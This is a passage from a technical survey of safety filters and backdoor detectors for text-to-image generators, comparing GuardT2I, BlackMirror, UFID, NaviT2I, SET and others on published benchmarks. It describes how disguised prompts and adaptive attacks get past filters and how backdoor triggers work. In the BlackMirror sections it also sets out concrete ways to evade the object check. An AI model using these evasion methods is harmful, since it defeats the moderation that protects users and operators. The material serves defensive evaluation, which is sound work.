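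GuardT2I translates the embedding of a user's prompt back into a sentence, then checks the sentence for any of 25 forbidden terms. If it finds none, a separate model measures how similar the sentence is to the original prompt. A forbidden term or a low similarity score stops the generator.

Suppose someone types "quiet library shelf vornt quibbazel roo" on the children's site. If the translation is "a clown reading in a library", the word list catches it. If the translation is "a circus performer with a painted face", it contains no words on the list, but it has little in common with a library shelf, so the similarity check should flag it.

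A large difference between the prompt and the language model's output is suspicious because the model has learned to reproduce ordinary captions. For "a white rabbit in a garden", it should return nearly the same words. A very different sentence suggests that the encoder extracted a meaning that a human reader would not find in the prompt, and someone who wants a harmless picture has little reason to write such a prompt. In the examples published by Yang and colleagues, ordinary prompts had similarity scores between 0.90 and 1.00, and attacks had scores between 0.01 and 0.37.

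Unfamiliar words can also lower the score. A harmless prompt for the cover of a book on criminological theory scored only 0.63 because the model garbled the title. A prompt for a fake news photo of Donald Trump in jail scored 0.74 and passed because the translation was accurate and contained no listed word. Since the harmless prompt scored lower than the fake news prompt, no single threshold could have classified both correctly.

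The second case shows the method's main weakness. If an attacker describes a forbidden subject in fluent language, the translation may be faithful, and the two texts will then match. The prompt for a circus performer with a round red nose could pass this way. The prompt might also be caught, because some of the published translations used an explicit word where the writer had avoided one.

### How well GuardT2I worked

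Yang and colleagues tested the system on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts from I2P and from four automatic attacks. I2P is a collection of about 4,700 human-written prompts on subjects such as violence, self-harm and sexual content. They compared the system with other detectors, including moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon and two open-source text classifiers.

GuardT2I's AUROC averaged 96.8% over six test sets, and the next best judge, OpenAI's service, averaged 91.5%. AUROC is the chance that a judge gives a random attack a more suspicious score than a random harmless prompt, so random guessing would give 50%. The paper's text gives GuardT2I's average as 98.4%, but that is the result for one attack, P4D. The false-positive rate is more useful to an operator, and the table shows it with each judge's threshold set to catch 95% of attacks.

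| Test prompts | GuardT2I | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 6.6% | 40.2% |
| I2P, sexual content only | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| I2P, all subjects | 35.0% | 59.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| P4D | 41.7% | 25.4% |
| Average | 19.3% | 27.6% |

A public service could hardly block one harmless prompt in five. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, 11.7% of attacks succeeded on average. The two judges had trouble with different attacks, which suggests they might do better together. Yang and colleagues propose running GuardT2I alongside other moderation tools but did not measure the combination.

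On four of the test sets, GuardT2I's word list alone had an average AUROC of 59.7%, its similarity check alone 94.6%, and both together 95.6%. The similarity check, which compares the two texts, therefore performed almost as well alone as with the word list.

For an attacker who knew the defence, the researchers modified MMA-Diffusion to minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{T2I}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{GuardT2I}}$$

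The left-hand term rewards prompts that produce a forbidden picture, and the right-hand term rewards prompts that resemble their own translation. These aims conflict because disguising the subject usually makes the prompt and its translation less alike. When $\alpha$ rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the share of 100 prompts that got past GuardT2I rose from 33% to 71%, but the share of those passing prompts that produced a forbidden picture fell from 36% to 13%. The overall success rate peaked at 16%, or 24% with twice as many search steps.

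The longer search took about half an hour per prompt, so an attacker would need roughly two hours of computing for one success, which is modest. The true success rate could be higher, because the test relied on Stable Diffusion's own safety checker to identify forbidden pictures, and it may have missed some.

In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, a separate group (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) re-tested GuardT2I on sets with equal numbers of harmless and unsafe prompts. Its AUROC was 96.9% for attacks and 87.2% for I2P prompts, but its accuracy was only 65.2% and 51.7%, where guessing would score 50%. GuardT2I still ranked the prompts fairly well, so its threshold was probably wrong for these prompts. An operator can't assume that a threshold chosen on one set of prompts will suit another.

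GuardT2I adds little or no delay. On the researchers' hardware it took 0.06 seconds, while Stable Diffusion took 17.8 seconds to generate its output. Both can start together, and GuardT2I can stop the generator early.

### Judging the picture while it forms

A judge can examine a diffusion model's denoising steps before the picture is complete. Yang, Shi and colleagues attached a small classifier to the image network of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The classifier takes the network's noise estimate at step 5 of 50 and predicts whether the picture will be unsafe. If it flags the request, the system skips the remaining steps.

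The researchers expected this to work against disguised prompts because such prompts must steer the image network towards the same pictures as plain ones. When they plotted disguised and plain prompts, the text embeddings formed separate groups, while the noise estimates overlapped. They trained the classifier on 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 ordinary photo captions, with no automatic attacks among them.

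Its accuracy was 91.0% on other I2P prompts and 93.9% on attacks, again mixed with equal numbers of harmless prompts. At a 95% detection rate, its average false-positive rate was 16.8%, less than half GuardT2I's 36.0% in the same tests. Checking at later steps didn't help much. Accuracy on I2P prompts fell to 80.8% at step 15 and recovered to 90.3% only at the last step.

However, the researchers labelled every I2P prompt as unsafe, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* that only 32% of the pictures made from I2P prompts were risky. The classifier flags about nine in ten of these prompts, so it must often be responding to something other than a forbidden picture. It may partly have learned to distinguish plain photo captions from the prompts of online art communities, which are the source of I2P. The main experiments also include no attack designed to fool the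 noise classifier, and all three generators are versions of Stable Diffusion.

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) also uses the early steps of generation, and reports that they already fix a picture's basic structure and layout while it still looks like noise to a person. *FlowGuard* (2026) addresses the difficulty of moving such a detector to another generator. Generators compress pictures in different ways, and strong noise hides the content in the early steps. FlowGuard converts the compressed picture into a rough image with a simple linear formula, filters out much of the noise, and trains its detector in stages of increasing difficulty.

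*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes a step further and trains a small probe to imitate a slower system that scores full images. That system combines two scores, one for nudity and one for moderation:

$$s = \lambda\,s^{\text{nude}} + (1-\lambda)\,s^{\text{mod}}$$

The probe estimates $s$ directly from the partly generated picture, and the researchers use it to train a generator to avoid unsafe pictures. The probe saves a lot of computation, but it would make a poor third judge alongside the two it imitates because it probably learned their mistakes too.

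All these detectors need access to the generator's internals, and a generator that builds pictures from tokens would need a different kind.

### Judging text and image together

Some images are easier to judge alongside their prompts. A round red nose is harmless in a picture of a reindeer, but if the prompt is about a circus, the nose probably belongs to a clown. Muneer and Woo (2025) trained one classifier to use both the prompt and the image in *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web*.

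Their system uses CLIP to turn the prompt and the picture into two sets of numbers. A mechanism called cross-attention then calculates how much weight each part of the prompt should give to each part of the picture:

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $Q$ comes from the text, $K$ comes from the image, and $d$ is the length of the embeddings. The classifier uses the weights in $A$ to combine information from the image with the text before making a prediction. Muneer and Woo trained it on a million prompt-image pairs, half of them unsafe.

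On human-written prompts, the system detected 92.9% of unsafe cases, compared with 78.6% for the most accurate existing filter tested. The system's precision was slightly lower, at 85.2% compared with 87.9%. Roughly three in ten test cases were unsafe, and the published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 6% to 8%. If one request in a thousand were unsafe, as in the earlier example, little more than 1% of the alarms would be correct.

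The new system's most striking result was against MMA-Diffusion, an attack that can alter both prompts and images. Given four tries, the attack succeeded against the three older filters 80% to 85% of the time and against the new system only 3.8% of the time. But Muneer and Woo had used MMA-Diffusion to make 20,000 of their training examples, so this result is weak evidence of how well the system handles attacks it wasn't trained on.

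Joint judging also loses information, because a combined classifier returns a single verdict, whereas separate judges can disagree and let the operator examine which stage raised the alarm. An attacker also needs to fool only one model. A combined classifier is therefore better used alongside other judges than in place of them.

### Four filters on the same prompts

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* is one of the few papers to directly measure several filters working together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues collected 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, from explicit pornography to company logos, and kept only prompts that had produced the intended risky content in a trial. Their main measure is the risk ratio, the share of prompts that produce at least one risky picture in two attempts. A vision-language model, given a description of what to look for, identifies risky pictures with 91.8% accuracy.

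Without added filters, eight open generators had risk ratios from 0.774 to 0.923. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest ratio, and the more capable models generally did worse, perhaps because they follow instructions better. Of nine defences that change the generator or steer it during generation, none handled every category well, and the stronger ones tended to reduce image quality.

The filter tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4. A keyword list and a text classifier screened the prompts. One image classifier screened the pictures for sexual content, and another, Q16, screened them for a wider range of disturbing material. Lower numbers in the table mean better protection.

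| Filter | Explicit pornography | Weapons and conflict | Theft and robbery | Logos | Average of 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.727 | 0.737 | 0.790 |
| Keyword list | 0.021 | 0.222 | 0.053 | 0.023 | 0.119 |
| Text classifier | 0.013 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.627 | 0.247 |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 0.172 | 0.816 | 0.682 | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| Q16 image classifier | 0.834 | 0.365 | 0.263 | 0.720 | 0.510 |
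| All four | 0.000 | 0.181 | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.089 |

(The paper prints 0.170 as the text classifier's average, but its 14 category scores average 0.247.)

Together, the four filters reduced the average risk ratio to 0.089, a quarter below the keyword list alone. If their misses had been independent within each category, the average would have been about 0.02. The filters evidently tend to miss the same prompts, like the judges with a shared blind spot in the earlier example. Combining them helped most where they had different strengths, such as theft, where the risk ratio fell from 0.053 to 0.008. It did not help with logos, because none of the other three filters was designed to find them.

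The main text doesn't give the rule for combining the filters. Most of the results fit a system that blocks a request when any filter flags it. The weapons results are an exception, because the full set of filters did worse than the text classifier alone, which scored 0.110. That may be a misprint, or the system may have used a different rule.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the keyword list's success. The researchers wrote the list for these risk categories after finding that existing lists covered too few of them. They had also polished the prompts to make their meaning clear, whereas an attacker would try to obscure it. More importantly, the filter results include no false-positive rate, and a filter that blocked every request would have a perfect risk ratio of zero.

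The researchers then tested five methods of disguising prompts. MMA-Diffusion, which replaces risky words with invented ones, often got past the keyword list but did worst against the text classifier. Methods that used a language model to write metaphors passed the text classifier more often. Each text judge caught prompts that the other missed, which is good evidence for using different kinds together. All the methods did well against the image classifiers. The full set of filters was more robust than single filters, though some attacks still succeeded.

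A series of filters can also leak information, because an attacker who times the responses may be able to tell whether an early or a later filter refused a prompt, and use this to improve the next attempt. Villa and colleagues propose adding delays so that refusals take as long as successful requests. They also suggest keeping a temporary list of bad prompts, so that repeats are refused without running the filters again, and hiding the language model's revised prompt from the user. These measures would make it harder for an attacker to target one judge at a time.

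### Signs that the judges are failing

Judges that agree suspiciously often may share an encoder, and an operator could easily choose such judges without noticing. For example, GuardT2I works on the embedding from Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, and Stable Diffusion's safety checker and both halves of Muneer and Woo's system also use CLIP.

Using one large model for several jobs carries a similar risk. *AtelierEval* (2026), a study of how well people and language models write image prompts, used GPT-5.2 to check both the prompts and the pictures. If GPT-5.2 doesn't recognise a forbidden symbol, it may miss the symbol in both the prompt and the picture.

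Villa and colleagues recommend using the same set of filters on all of a company's generators, so that attackers can't learn from the differences between them. This would bring older products up to the newest standard, but a disguised prompt that got past the filters on one generator would then get past them on all the others. They suggest that an older generator could keep its own CLIP model for making pictures and use a newer one for filtering. The filter would then judge a different embedding from the one the generator uses, so the operator would still need a judge for the generator's embedding.

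GuardT2I may also raise false alarms on medical and art prompts. Its word list includes "breast" and "nude", so a faithful translation of a prompt for a breast-screening leaflet or a museum's marble nude could trigger an alarm. The similarity score can't prevent this, because GuardT2I checks the word list first. An operator could send such prompts to the image judge instead of blocking them immediately.

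It is unclear how often judges wrongly flag medical or art prompts, since neither *GuardT2I* nor *T2I-RiskyPrompt* gives a separate false-positive rate for them. In *AtelierEval*, the generator Flux-Pro refused only 5 of 7,200 prompts, and human experts judged all five to be safe. A site for doctors or art students would still have to measure the rate on its own users' requests.

Judges may also disagree because they handle some languages better than others. Muneer and Woo list training only on English as a limitation of their system. If a user asks in Hungarian for a picture of a garden, a large language model may interpret the request correctly while the text encoder extracts something unrelated, so GuardT2I measures a large gap. The opposite case is more dangerous. If the generator correctly interprets a Hungarian request for a clown but the prompt judge doesn't, the request may pass.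 Either problem would show up as a sharp change in the detection rate or false-positive rate from one language to another.

Villa and colleagues suggest translating prompts into a well-supported language before the filters run. The generator should then receive the translated prompt as well. Otherwise, the judges and the generator work from different texts, and a mistranslation could hide the clown from every judge except the one that checks the picture.

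## Comparing the finished image with the prompt

A check for forbidden content won't flag a picture of a cat when the user asked for a dog, so an operator has to compare the picture with the prompt to notice the swap. This comparison matters most for backdoors, because the picture a backdoored model makes from a prompt containing the trigger may be the only visible sign of tampering.

### What a backdoor does to the picture

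A backdoor may change the whole picture or very little of it. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts backdoors into four groups by their effect. The table gives an example of each from the paper's experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Effect | Attack | Trigger | What the doctored model draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced object | EvilEdit | The words "beautiful cat" | A zebra instead of the cat |
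| Added patch | BadT2I | A zero-width space | The requested scene with a patch showing the Boya Tower |
| Changed style | Rickrolling | "ô" for "o", as in "phôto" | The requested scene in black and white |
| One fixed image | VillanDiffusion | The word "latte" | The same picture, whatever else the prompt contains |

Several of these attacks come in more than one version. BadT2I can also turn a dog into a cat. Its trigger, the zero-width space, is invisible on the screen, so a user could copy it from a website along with a prompt without noticing. An innocent user might type "beautiful cat" anyway.

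When an attack replaces an object, adds a patch or changes the style, most of the image still matches the prompt. A test that measures only the overall match can easily miss the change.

### One similarity score for the whole picture

The simplest test uses CLIP to turn the prompt $x$ and the picture $I$ into embeddings, $\phi_t(x)$ and $\phi_i(I)$, and measures the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{\phi_t(x)\cdot\phi_i(I)}{\lVert\phi_t(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi_i(I)\rVert}$$

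The operator raises an alarm when $s$ falls below a threshold. In practice $s$ is only about 0.3 even when the picture fits the prompt well, so the test depends on how far the score drops when a backdoor is active. The appendix to *BlackMirror* gives the average scores.

| Backdoor | Harmless prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed image (VillanDiffusion) | 0.2920 | 0.1979 |
| Dog becomes cat (BadT2I) | 0.3206 | 0.3046 |
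| Dog becomes cat (PaaS) | 0.3158 | 0.2129 |
| Added patch (BadT2I) | 0.3206 | 0.3203 |
| Black and white (BadT2I) | 0.3206 | 0.3190 |

The fixed image is unrelated to the prompt, so its CLIP score drops by about a third. When BadT2I replaces the dog with a cat, the score drops by only 5%, because CLIP condenses the whole picture into one list of numbers, and a cat under an umbrella in a park has much in common with a dog in the same scene. Adding the patch has almost no effect on the score.

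PaaS, which hides its swap behind an invented word, also turns dogs into cats, but its score drops slightly more than that of the fixed image, perhaps because its pictures lost more of the rest of the prompt. Whether CLIP can detect a replaced object therefore seems to depend on how well the attack preserves everything else in the prompt, which a careful attacker has good reason to do.

The CLIP score detected 56% of the BadT2I cats but also flagged 44% of harmless prompts, which is only slightly better than chance. It detected every fixed image, but with a false-positive rate of 64%. A better threshold would probably have avoided many of those false positives, because the average scores for fixed images and harmless pictures are so far apart, but no threshold would work well for the patch.

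The operator also needs a clean copy of CLIP. Rickrolling plants its backdoor in the generator's text encoder, so if the check reuses that encoder, the trigger can change "dog" to "cat" in the check too.

### Looking for images that stay too similar

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *UFID*, look for a different sign of a backdoor. A trigger that forces one image on the user should keep doing so when the rest of the prompt changes. UFID tests this in four steps:

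1. Add a random, unrelated phrase to the end of the prompt, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", and repeat with other phrases.
2. Generate an image from each version.
3. Turn the images into embeddings and measure the similarity of every pair.
4. Flag the prompt if the images are too similar overall.

For $n$ images $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and an image encoder $f$, the score is, up to a constant factor, the average over all pairs:

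$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(f(y_i),\,f(y_j)\big)$$

Suppose a doctored model returns a red umbrella whenever the prompt contains the trigger. If the prompt is "A dog in a park" with the trigger, the model returns a red umbrella both when "Iron Man" is added and when the dishwasher is added, so $D$ is high. With a clean model, the odd phrases would appear in the scene or at least alter it, so the images would vary more. The operator needs a small set of clean prompts to measure normal variation.

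The method works when a trigger always produces the same image. The appendix to *BlackMirror* reports that images from VillanDiffusion's triggered prompts had an average similarity of 0.9446, compared with 0.8167 for harmless prompts. For BadT2I's attack that replaces dogs with cats, the averages were 0.7569 for triggered prompts and 0.7484 for harmless ones. A doctored model can draw a cat beside Iron Man and a cat beside a dishwasher, and these images differ about as much as two pictures of dogs would. The patch and black-and-white style attacks gave 0.7667 and 0.7643, also close to the harmless figure.

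Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID will do less well when the attacker's images are as varied as clean ones, and they suggest adding other information to the check. In their tests on Stable Diffusion, UFID's AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.96 for VillanDiffusion and between 0.81 and 0.82 for an attack that replaces objects.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, re-tested UFID with ordinary photo captions and found a wider gap. UFID's AUROC was at least 95.7% on two versions of VillanDiffusion, but 47.6% on BadT2I's patch and 42.7% on EvilEdit (guessing would give 50%). On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a different type of image network, UFID scored 48.3% even against a version of Rickrolling that changes the entire image. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the newer model's sensitivity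 to small changes in the prompt. If an added phrase alters the picture even when the trigger is present, UFID can't detect the attack by checking whether the picture stays the same.

An attacker who knows about UFID can try to make the triggered images more varied. Guan and colleagues simulated this by mixing ordinary pictures into the set the trigger was meant to produce. Detection got worse as the share of ordinary pictures rose, but the backdoor also stopped producing the intended image. They tested this on a small generator that takes no text, with one fixed image as the target. An attacker who would accept any picture of a cat doesn't face the same trade-off.

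### Comparing object by object

BlackMirror builds on the observations that a triggered image differs from the prompt in some particular way and that the same difference recurs when the rest of the prompt changes. The CLIP score uses the first observation and UFID uses something like the second, but each method evaluates the image as a whole. BlackMirror applies both observations to individual objects, patches and styles.

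Suppose a user of a doctored model types "a dog under an umbrella in a park", with an invisible trigger at the start, and the image shows a cat. The check first has a language model (Qwen-8B in the experiments) list the objects in the prompt:

$$O_{\text{ins}} = \{\text{dog},\ \text{umbrella},\ \text{park}\}$$

A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then lists the objects in the image. It does this $K$ times with some randomness in its answers, and the check keeps an object only if it appears in at least half of the lists:

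$$O_{\text{res}} = \Big\{\,o : \sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[o\in O_i]\ \ge\ \lceil K/2\rceil\,\Big\}$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[o\in O_i]$ is 1 if object $o$ is in list $i$ and 0 otherwise. With the five lists that the published settings request, an object needs three mentions. Say that all five lists contain the cat and the umbrella, four contain the park, three contain a tree and one contains a bench. The bench drops out, and

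$$O_{\text{res}} = \{\text{cat},\ \text{umbrella},\ \text{park},\ \text{tree}\}$$

The language model matches up different names for the same thing, such as "puppy" and "dog". Comparing the two lists then gives three groups:

$$\begin{aligned}
O_{\text{safe}} &= O_{\text{ins}}\cap O_{\text{res}} = \{\text{umbrella},\ \text{park}\}\\
O_{\text{new}} &= O_{\text{res}}\setminus O_{\text{safe}} = \{\text{cat},\ \text{tree}\}\\
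O_{\text{lost}} &= O_{\text{ins}}\setminus O_{\text{safe}} = \{\text{dog}\}
\end{aligned}$$

The cat, the tree and the missing dog are all suspicious at this point, although a tree in a park is ordinary. To tell them apart, the check removes some of the safe objects from the prompt at random and generates new images. The new prompts might be "a dog under an umbrella", "a dog in a park" and "a dog", each with the trigger still at the start. If a backdoor is responsible for the cat, the cat should appear in every image, while the tree should appear in only some.

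For each new image $i$, the check has the vision-language model answer whether the image contains the object $o$, yes or no. It takes the model's raw scores for the two answers, $l_{\text{yes}}$ and $l_{\text{no}}$, and converts them into a probability:

$$s^{(i)}(o) = \frac{e^{\,l_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\,l_{\text{yes}}}+e^{\,l_{\text{no}}}}$$

For a new object, the stability score is the average probability that it is present in the $N$ new images. For a lost object, it is the average probability that it is absent:

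$$s_{\text{new}}(o)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s^{(i)}(o),\qquad s_{\text{lost}}(o)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-s^{(i)}(o)\big)$$

The final score is the highest stability score of any suspicious object, and the check raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Li and colleagues used $N=5$ and $\tau=0.999$. With invented probabilities for the five images, the example could look like this:

| Object | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Stability score |
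|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat present | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 0.9995 | 0.9997 |
| Tree present | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Dog present | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.996 (absent) |

The cat's score of 0.9997 is above the threshold, so the check raises an alarm and can report the cat as the reason. The missing dog alone would not have triggered the alarm.

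The same procedure checks for patches and styles, but with different questions. For a patch, the vision-language model answers whether any region looks pasted in. For a style, it picks from six options (oil painting, watercolour, sketch, black-and-white, cyberpunk and pixel art) or answers "none". The check here only needs "yes" to score higher than "no", without the 0.999 threshold. An alarm for any one of objects, patches or style flags the prompt.

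### How well BlackMirror worked

Li and colleagues tested eight backdoors, with triggers in half of the prompts. The table groups their results by effect, averaging them when several attacks had the same effect. F1, $2PR/(P+R)$, combines precision ($P$) and the detection rate ($R$, which the paper calls recall), and is high only if both are high.

| Effect | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | False-positive rate | UFID's F1 |
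|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced object (4 attacks) | 91.3% | 92.8% | 92.1% | 7.2% | 71.3% |
| Added patch (1) | 85.7% | 96.0% | 90.6% | 16.0% | 68.9% |
| Changed style (2) | 80.4% | 98.0% | 88.3% | 24.0% | 66.7% |
| One fixed image (1) | 66.7% | 100% | 80.0% | 28.1% | 90.9% |
| All eight attacks | 84.8% | 95.4% | 89.5% | 15.1% | 72.3% |

BlackMirror did much better than UFID except on the fixed image, the case UFID suits best. The improvement on replaced objects is the most useful result because a single similarity score tends to fail there.

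The false-positive rates are less encouraging. The text of the paper gives rates below 5% for replaced objects, but its table lists 14.3% for BadT2I and 10.3% for EvilEdit. At the table's average rates, if one prompt in a thousand contained a trigger, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real.

The samples also appear to be small. The paper describes 200 prompts for each attack, but the published percentages fit tests with only 50, about half of them harmless. One extra false alarm would then change the false-positive rate by about four percentage points. The rate of zero for PaaS would be based on 27 harmless prompts, and a true rate of about 10% could plausibly have produced the same result.

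The second round of images is essential. In tests without it, the average false-positive rate was 93.1%, because nearly every image contains something the prompt didn't mention. Using five new images instead of one reduced the false-positive rate from 56.3% to 28.1% for the fixed-image attack and from 25.0% to 14.3% for BadT2I's cat attack, but the rate stayed at 20% for Rickrolling's black-and-white style attack.

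The results are sensitive to the threshold. On BadT2I's cats, $\tau=0.5$ caught every attack but flagged half of the harmless prompts. At 0.999 the detection rate was about 90%, and at 0.9999 it dropped to 50% without reducing false alarms. The results at 0.999 match those in the main test, so the researchers seem to have chosen the threshold using the same attacks they tested it on.

A second set of targets is a fairer test, and the average F1 was almost as high, at 88.5%. The main exception was a backdoor that turned motorbikes into bikes, which BlackMirror caught only 52% of the time. This may be partly because the instructions for comparing the two lists tell the language model to count two objects as the same if one is a type of the other or if they look alike in most images, so "bike" could pass as a match for "motorbike". A looser comparison reduces false alarms but also misses swaps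 between similar things, and an attacker can choose to make such swaps.

### Ways around the object check

The threshold of 0.999 has a consequence that an attacker could exploit. For the average of five probabilities to exceed 0.999, every one of them must exceed 0.995. If a single new image shows a dog instead of a cat, the cat's score drops to about 0.8 and there is no alarm. A backdoor that worked only four times in five, independently each time, would produce cats in all five images with probability

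$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

The check would therefore miss about two thirds of the cats that users received. The attacker loses one success in five, which they may find acceptable.

An attacker could also choose a trigger word whose object still appears correctly in the image. BlackMirror assumes that any object that matches the prompt in this way has nothing to do with the trigger. Suppose the word "umbrella" turns dogs into cats, but the umbrella still appears in the picture. BlackMirror treats the umbrella as harmless and removes it from some of the new prompts. Those images show dogs, so BlackMirror dismisses the cat as a random error and doesn't report an attack. The tests don't cover this case, because the trigger in the published examples is an odd character, an invented word or a phrase whose object the model fails to draw correctly. They also don't include an attacker who designs a backdoor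 to evade BlackMirror.

An attacker could evade this check even more easily by using a style that isn't on its list. All the styles in the tests (black-and-white, pixel art and oil painting) are among the six options given to the vision-language model. If a backdoor imitated Picasso, the model might choose "oil painting", or it might choose "none" and let the image pass. An operator could add more options, but can't list every style an attacker might choose.

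### Five votes from one model

All five lists in the majority vote come from the same vision-language model, so voting reduces random mistakes but not those the model makes consistently. If each list independently has a 20% chance of wrongly mentioning a bench, the bench appears in three or more lists only 5.8% of the time. In the experiments, the vote reduced the false-positive rate for replaced objects by about five percentage points and saved about four seconds per prompt because it left fewer objects to check.

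A mistake that the model makes every time gets all five votes. If it always labels a pangolin as an anteater, the comparison will find a lost object and a new one in a correct picture of a pangolin. The second round doesn't help, because the same model mislabels the pangolins in the new images too. Such errors can also help an attacker. If the model can't distinguish two breeds of dog, a backdoor that swaps them will pass every time.

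The generator can cause the same problem. If a clean model has never learned to draw an abacus, the abacus will be missing from every image, and BlackMirror can't distinguish this from a backdoor that removes the abacus.

The published tests might not reveal the judge's blind spots either, because a vision-language model also decided whether each triggered image showed the attacker's effect. If the model found no effect, the researchers counted the image as harmless. This is a sensible way to handle triggers that fail, but if the judge and the grading model make the same mistake about an image, it counts as a correct result. Labeling even a few hundred of the images by hand would show how often this happens.

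It is unclear how much the results depend on using Qwen2.5-VL as the judge, since BlackMirror has no published results with another vision-language model. The closest evidence is a comparison in the appendix to *BlackMirror*, where Qwen2.5-VL was used to detect the attacks directly, without the lists and the second round. Its average F1 was 69.3%, compared with 89.5% for the full method. CLIP with separate scores for different regions of the picture reached 71.1%. The full procedure clearly improves on the model alone, especially for patches, where F1 rose from 54.4% to 90.6%. But a weaker or stronger judge might still change the results, and Li and colleagues name the reliance on this model as a limitation.

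The operator could improve the vote by collecting the five lists from vision-language models with different developers, which may not all confuse pangolins with anteaters. This would make the vote a real multi-model check. The models would probably also disagree more about harmless details such as benches and trees, so the operator would have to measure the false-positive rate again.

### Detectors that read the model's internals

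An operator who has the generator's weights can look for the trigger's effect inside the image network, without waiting for a finished picture. Detectors that do this examine only one model, but they are the main alternative to comparing the prompt with the picture.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, introduced the first such detector for text-to-image generators. It uses cross-attention, the calculation that sets how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. In a clean model, the map for "dog" and the map for "umbrella" cover different areas. Wang and colleagues found that a trigger makes the other words' maps resemble its own. Their simpler test measures how far the maps $M^{(1)},\dots,M^{(L)}$ of the $L$ words or word pieces are from their average $\bar M$:

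$$F = \frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\rVert_F$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared differences. A low $F$ means that the maps are too alike. A second test looks at how the maps vary together, using a classifier trained on 3,000 harmless and 3,000 triggered prompts. T2IShield reached an F1 of 88.9% on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, but later attacks disturb the attention maps less.

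NaviT2I, the detector that Zhai and colleagues developed, removes one word at a time and measures how much the activity in the image network changes. For the prompt $c$ and the version $c_k$ without word $k$, it computes

$$V_k = \frac{\delta(c,c_k)}{\lVert E_{txt}(c)-E_{txt}(c_k)\rVert}$$

where $\delta$ is the change in activity, added up over the network's layers, and the denominator is the change in the text embedding. Removing "dog" changes the meaning of the prompt a good deal, so a large change in activity is normal. Removing an odd character should change little, and if the activity shifts a lot, the character is suspicious. NaviT2I compares the largest $V_k$ with the average of the more ordinary ones. It sets the alarm threshold from clean prompts alone, at 1.2 standard deviations above their average score. If those scores follow a bell curve, about 11.5% of harmless prompts will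 exceed the threshold.

The network needs to run only its first denoising step for each version, because the prompt has most of its influence early on. On the same graphics card, NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.4 for T2IShield and 33.0 for UFID. Its average AUROC over eight attacks was 96.3%. In BlackMirror's tests, NaviT2I had a slightly lower F1 than BlackMirror (87.1% against 89.5%) but also a lower false-positive rate (9.3% against 15.1%).

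Both T2IShield and NaviT2I have trouble when the trigger isn't a word. Zhai and colleagues tried to train a backdoor that responds to writing style, but it worked only 28.5% of the time, and they left more sophisticated versions for later. Another attack, IBA, has since succeeded using a sentence pattern as its trigger. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) included IBA in a comparison of detectors and proposed a new detector, SET. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

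| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 37.4 | 99.9 | 28.7 | 49.0 | 13.7 | 45.7 |
| T2IShield, second test | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.8 | 45.0 | 5.5 | 69.3 |
| NaviT2I | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 70.8 | 54.9 | 85.0 |
| SET | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 83.4 | 92.9 | 95.1 |

UFID's 13.7% on IBA is far worse than guessing, so triggered prompts usually produced *less* similar images than harmless ones. The added phrase may have broken the sentence pattern that activates the backdoor, so only the original prompt set it off. BlackMirror also rewrites the prompt and could have the same problem, but its published tests don't include IBA.

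SET leaves the prompt alone and disturbs the attention calculation instead. The network normally turns its attention scores $S$ into weights and uses them to combine the information $V$ from the words. SET multiplies the scores by a factor $\lambda$ first:

$$R^{\lambda} = \text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

A factor above 1 concentrates attention on the strongest words, and a factor below 1 spreads it more evenly. SET tries five factors between 0.2 and 20 and measures how far the response moves from the normal one during the first five denoising steps. It learns the usual range of movement from 1,000 clean prompts and flags anything outside that range, so it needs no examples of attacks.

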